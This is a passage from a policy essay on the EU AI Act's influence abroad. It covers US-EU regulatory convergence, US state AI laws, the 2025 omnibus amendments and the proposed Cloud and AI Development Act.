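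Crum doubts that "Brussels effect" is the right description. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments that don't know which rules will work try different ones, watch each other's results and copy what seems useful. He thinks the theory fits AI better than privacy, because privacy law could build on long experience, while the risks of AI are much more uncertain. The theory would predict South Korea's selective borrowing. The EU borrows too. Almada points out that the Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

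This is close to what MacCarthy and Propp expected of the draft in 2021. The weakness of Crum's theory is that it fits almost any result short of wholesale copying, and he places it on a spectrum with the Brussels effect. The evidence for it would be better if the EU revised the Act because of something South Korea or Brazil had learned.

The main reply to the sceptics is that large companies cannot ignore the EU market. The Brussels Times article argues that the Act's foreign reach and large fines make it safer for a global company to adopt the Act as its benchmark everywhere. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Act will hardly affect Microsoft or Google, but not to Kaminski and Selbst, because Microsoft could follow the Act in every country without any parliament copying it. The article also concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their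 European services.

### Police facial recognition in the United States

Propp's 2023 prediction concerned the Act's limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which neither companies nor markets are likely to spread abroad. The limits have exceptions for purposes such as finding crime victims, preventing terrorist attacks and searching for people suspected of the most serious crimes. A police department in Chicago sells nothing in Europe, so it has no reason to follow them. Nor does an American supplier need to impose them on its American customers. The GDPR influenced the American privacy debate partly because American companies were already complying with it, and the facial recognition limits create no such pressure.

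American legislators could still read the EU's list of permitted purposes and be persuaded that it strikes a sensible balance. But their debate began before the Act. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and in April 2021, a week after the Commission published its draft, MacCarthy and Propp noted that some American cities and states had already banned or heavily regulated the technology. San Francisco's ban could therefore influence a new state law as much as the Act does.

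The clearest sign of EU influence would be an American bill that adopted the EU's list of exceptions, or its distinction between live identification and later searches of recorded footage. Colorado's law, a common example of the Act's influence in the United States, is not evidence of this because it deals with decisions in areas such as employment and housing. Propp's prediction remains unproven, but he worded it so loosely that debate in a state legislature might be enough to fulfill it.

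## Whether US and European rules will converge or divide

In April 2021 MacCarthy and Propp wrote that the United States would not copy the draft AI Act's structure of cross-industry rules, checks before sale and monitoring afterwards. Presidents Obama and Trump had both left AI to individual agencies, and MacCarthy and Propp expected Biden to do much the same. They thought that different regulatory philosophies, and a different balance of business, consumer and civil society interests, would "sharply limit trans-Atlantic ambition".

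They also thought both governments would find cooperation politically attractive. They suggested letting American companies certify themselves against the EU's criteria, funding joint research, and bringing specialised regulators together.

### The 2021 proposals for cooperation

The self-certification idea came from the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. An American company declared to the US Commerce Department that it followed an agreed set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against it if it did not. MacCarthy and Propp only sketched the AI version. For the Ohio firm with the hiring tool, it would presumably work like this:

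1. The firm tests and documents its tool against the EU's criteria for high-risk systems.
2. It certifies to a US agency that the tool meets them.
3. The agency lists the firm and can penalise it if the certificate turns out to be false.
4. European authorities accept the certificate, so a German employer can use the tool.

This would not save the firm much work, because the final Act already lets it carry out its own conformity assessment. The EU might gain more, because a German authority would struggle to collect a fine in Ohio, but an American agency could punish an Ohio company for a false declaration.

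The Privacy Shield was an awkward model, though. The EU's Court of Justice had struck it down in July 2020, nine months before the article appeared, because it did not adequately protect Europeans' fundamental rights. Its 2023 replacement survived a first court challenge in September 2025, but Burwell and Propp report that the challenger has appealed. The replacement also relies on American oversight bodies, but the Trump administration removed three members of one in January 2025, and by June 2026 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), a conference summary. A scheme for hiring tools would raise fewer questions about surveillance, but it would still depend on American officials enforcing European standards.

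MacCarthy and Propp also mentioned mutual recognition, under which each side would accept the other's conformity assessments. This would matter most for products that need an outside check, such as medical devices, because an American laboratory could then check them for both markets. Article 39 of the final Act allows this if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. The EU and the United States do not appear to have agreed on either mutual recognition or self-certification for AI.

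Joint research went further, probably because it does not require agreement on rules. In January 2023 the US and the EU signed an arrangement to work together on AI for weather forecasting, health, electricity grids and a few other public purposes.

Under the proposal for regulators, American agencies responsible for finance, consumer protection or employment would compare approaches with their European counterparts, and perhaps eventually recognise some of each other's rules. The nearest thing to this was the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States set up in June 2021. One of its ten working groups worked on a joint roadmap, released in December 2022, for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. But the council's formal agenda left out active disputes and pending legislation, so it was not a place to negotiate over the AI Act. In 2022 Burwell and Propp called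 its policy results "modest", although they saw it as a useful forum and wanted to give it more to do. The council last met under Biden in April 2024, and the seven recommendations in their 2026 report do not mention it.

Shared methods of measurement may still make it cheaper for a company to meet both US and EU requirements, but they do not remove any of the Ohio firm's duties under the Act.

### The warning about separate blocs

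In 2022, Burwell and Propp warned that the digital world could split into blocs. They accepted that every government has the right to regulate its own digital economy, but they objected that the EU makes other countries follow its rules "even in their own territory". They thought the EU and the United States might well end up in different blocs if other governments copied this approach.

Burwell and Propp expected this to make it harder to transfer data or trade in products containing AI, even between allies. They thought China and Russia would gain influence in the international bodies that manage the internet, and that many developing countries might align with them. They wanted democracies to agree on common rules instead, perhaps starting from the OECD's principles on AI. They also suggested a procedure for settling disputes over discriminatory digital rules, like the one trading nations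 built for goods.

The Atlantic Council's Europe Center thanked Google and Amazon Web Services among its sponsors in the report. The council says its donors do not determine its conclusions, but both companies have a large commercial interest in keeping the European market open.

The EU responds that it regulates only its own market. "We set our own standards. We set our own regulations," Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2025. In December the United States denied visas to five Europeans associated with content moderation laws, and the Commission invoked its "sovereign right to regulate economic activity", according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Trump Administration Targets Europe's Content Moderation Laws*.

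This is a good answer for most of the AI Act. The Ohio firm can sell one version of its hiring tool in Munich and another in Chicago. Selling the European version in both cities is a commercial choice, so "even in their own territory" overstates what the Act requires. The phrase is more accurate where a company cannot limit a duty to Europe, as with the copyright policy for a model trained in Texas.

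But the EU's answer is about its right to regulate, which Burwell and Propp never disputed. They worried about the total cost if every large market writes its own rules, and a law can add to that cost even if it applies only inside the jurisdiction that passed it.

### American policy since 2025

The federal government has not moved towards the EU's approach. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he said were designed to harm American technology. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to the removal of EU digital rules. The main targets have been the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, rather than the AI Act. But Vice President JD Vance has warned that excessive regulation of AI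 could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

American opposition to EU digital rules will probably outlast Trump. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, by the trade specialist Emily Benson, describes a longstanding view in both parties that EU regulation of US technology companies is inherently discriminatory.

In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American companies that applying foreign content rules to consumers in the United States might be an unfair practice under American law. If the FTC took the same view of AI rules, an American company that followed the EU's standards everywhere, as the Brussels effect predicts, would run a legal risk at home. The FTC seems unlikely to object to something like bias testing, since it is hard to see how a fairer hiring tool would harm an American applicant. It seems more likely to object to rules that restrict what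 a chatbot may say.

American states have done more. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, New York's RAISE Act sets rules for reporting incidents, and Illinois has passed SB 315, the first American law to require independent safety audits. Joseph Dunne, a researcher at George Washington University, told the conference that these states were legislating in ways similar to Europe. Trump has issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist.

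| Duty | AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Manage severe risks from the most powerful models | Developers assess and reduce them, and answer to the AI Office | California makes developers publish their approach |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, in California and New York |
| Independent audit | No routine audit, but the AI Office can evaluate a model | Yes, in Illinois |
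| Assess a hiring tool before sale | Yes, from December 2027 | No |

The three laws resemble the AI Act only in its rules for powerful general-purpose models, and even there the details differ. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation, while fines under the AI Act rise with a company's turnover. None of the three laws has anything like the Act's long list of high-risk uses.

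MacCarthy and Propp's forecast that the United States would not copy the Act's comprehensive structure has therefore held up. The convergence is in an area that the 2021 draft did not cover. It is hard to tell how much of it is imitation, because legislators in Sacramento and Brussels were worrying about the same models at around the same time.

Public opinion does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, told the same conference that a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries found broadly similar views on AI among Germans and Americans. The survey covered policing and the military, so its findings may not apply to hiring tools. But they fit MacCarthy and Propp's explanation, which relied on regulatory traditions and organised interests rather than what voters want.

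### What drove the omnibus

The rules could also converge if the EU gave up some of its own. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. In December, MacCarthy and Propp called its changes to the AI Act "minor modifications" that left the act's basic protections in place, disagreeing with the many people who saw the proposal as a retreat. They attributed the proposal more to "home-grown fears" that regulation was holding back European companies than to pressure from the Trump administration.

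Their evidence was mostly the Commission's other actions. The Commission left the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act unchanged, even though the Trump administration disliked these laws most. In the same week, it began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. By 8 December it had also opened competition investigations into Meta and Google over AI, and fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act.

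Heesen and Ekstrand (2025) give the opposite account in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*. They write that the proposal followed "intense pressure" from technology companies and the Trump administration, citing Vance's speech and Trump's tariff threats. The speech and threats show that there was pressure, but not that it changed the Commission's position.

The timing supports MacCarthy and Propp. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final law, EU leaders asked in October 2024 for action on two reports about Europe's weak competitiveness, one of them by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. On 8 November they called for a "simplification revolution". Trump had won the election three days earlier but would not take office until January. The European Commission also gave competitiveness and lighter burdens as its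 aims when it proposed the omnibus, though it would be unlikely to say so if it were giving in to US pressure.

The Commission may have responded to American pressure even though it left the platform laws alone. Benson notes that EU officials refused to repeal those laws but signalled that they might enforce them less strictly, and that would be a concession without any amendment. Delaying part of the AI Act may also have been easier than changing the laws Trump had attacked by name. On balance, European worries look like the main cause of the delay, though American pressure may have made it easier to agree on.

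After MacCarthy and Propp wrote their article, lawmakers changed other parts of the proposal besides its rules on dates, registration and AI literacy. The Commission had proposed letting companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias whenever this was "necessary", but the final law keeps the stricter test of "strictly necessary", as its recitals confirm. Lawmakers also cut two months from the extra time the Commission had proposed for marking AI output. Newer systems got no extra time, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

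After a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, lawmakers also added the ban on intimate images made without consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A parliament anxious to please the Trump administration would probably not have responded to an American product with a new ban. However, Parliament's response does not explain why the Commission proposed the omnibus.

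Manufacturers got more relief. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can add requirements for AI under the separate machinery law. A narrower definition of "safety component" also leaves out AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance. Apart from the delay, "minor" is still a fair description of the changes for hiring tools, but it is less accurate for makers of industrial robots.

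One of the protections that MacCarthy and Propp said would survive is also narrower than they suggested. They wrote that providers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, this duty falls instead on certain deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Neither the Ohio firm nor an ordinary private employer in Munich that uses its tool has to do the assessment.

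MacCarthy and Propp doubted that the omnibus would achieve its purpose. They thought Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws better explained its lack of large technology companies. They also thought the EU was copying the wrong part of American policy, because deregulation mattered less than subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and priority access to energy for data centres. If the EU takes this advice, its policy will become more like America's, but with the aim of depending less on American companies.

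### From exporting rules to limiting dependence

Limiting the role of foreign companies was already part of digital sovereignty in 2022, alongside building European technology and setting global standards. By February 2026, limiting their role had become much more important. Burwell and Propp wrote that the debate had moved from whether to limit non-EU companies to how many limits to impose, of what type and in which sectors. They cited a European Parliament estimate that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

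They attributed much of the change to the Trump administration. In early 2025 it briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and it reportedly threatened to cut the country off from the Starlink satellite network. Europeans began to ask whether an American president could also cut off their cloud services.

Burwell and Propp's seven recommendations are more modest than what they had hoped for in 2022:

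- The EU should not routinely accept a worse or more expensive product because its maker is European.
- Both sides should tone down their rhetoric.
- They should negotiate legal agreements where their rules collide, for example on police access to data.
- The EU should identify trusted foreign suppliers, perhaps on the basis of NATO membership.
- It should restrict foreign suppliers only in sectors where a failure would have serious consequences.
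- It should generally prefer rules about conduct, such as where a company stores data, to rules about who owns the company.
- Member states should apply the requirements consistently.

In 2022 they asked whether democracies might build a common institution for digital trade. Four years later they seem to assume that the EU will impose some restrictions, and most of their advice is about keeping those restrictions narrow. They still want the European market to stay open to American companies. But the agreements they recommend require both sides to be willing, and the Trump administration has paused the talks on police access to data without explaining why.

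The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Propp explains in his article on the proposal that three American companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. The act would set four levels of assurance for cloud contracts with public authorities, mainly in areas such as security, defence, border control and justice. Each level adds to the one below it.

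| Level | What the provider must show | Share of public data contracts, as estimated by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which can be an American company's subsidiary, hosts the data in the EU; no foreign law makes the provider report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | About 70% |
| 2 | Foreign governments cannot get at the data or shut off the service | About 20% |
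| 3 | The provider is free of foreign control | Less than 10% |
| 4 | Its components and products are free of foreign control too, and it has the highest European cybersecurity certification | About 1% |

Under the AI Act, an American company can enter the European AI market by following the rules, which gives the Brussels effect its force. But at levels 3 and 4, it could follow every rule about conduct and still fail because of who controls it.

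Dunne expected American firms to be able to compete at the lower two levels. Propp is less sure, because even level 1 may conflict with American laws on reporting software flaws. Level 2 conflicts with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators demand data that a cloud company stores abroad. It also conflicts with sanctions law, which can force a company to cut off a customer.

An authority could still choose a provider that does not meet the requirements if it had no adequate alternative, which might keep many contracts open to American companies. Providers from certain friendly countries could also qualify at level 3, but only if those countries do not force companies to interrupt services, for example through sanctions. The United States would probably not meet this condition.

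Levels 3 and 4 together cover at most about 11 percent of contracts. The French provider OVHcloud has estimated that European companies need 15 percent of public procurement reserved for them to reach a competitive size. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the proposal might annoy American companies without doing enough for European ones.

Propp finds it ironic that some European governments have the same powers they object to. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all demand evidence stored abroad. EU sanctions have led an American cloud company to suspend service to a customer outside the EU. The AI Act's effects test also extends EU law to companies abroad. The US government is no more consistent, since it defends the CLOUD Act but complains when European content rules affect American companies.

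The EU has tried to block foreign laws before, with a statute against other countries' sanctions and a ban on handing over certain non-personal data to foreign investigators. Propp writes that neither has been notably effective, and he suspects the conflicts in the new proposal may be less troublesome than they look.
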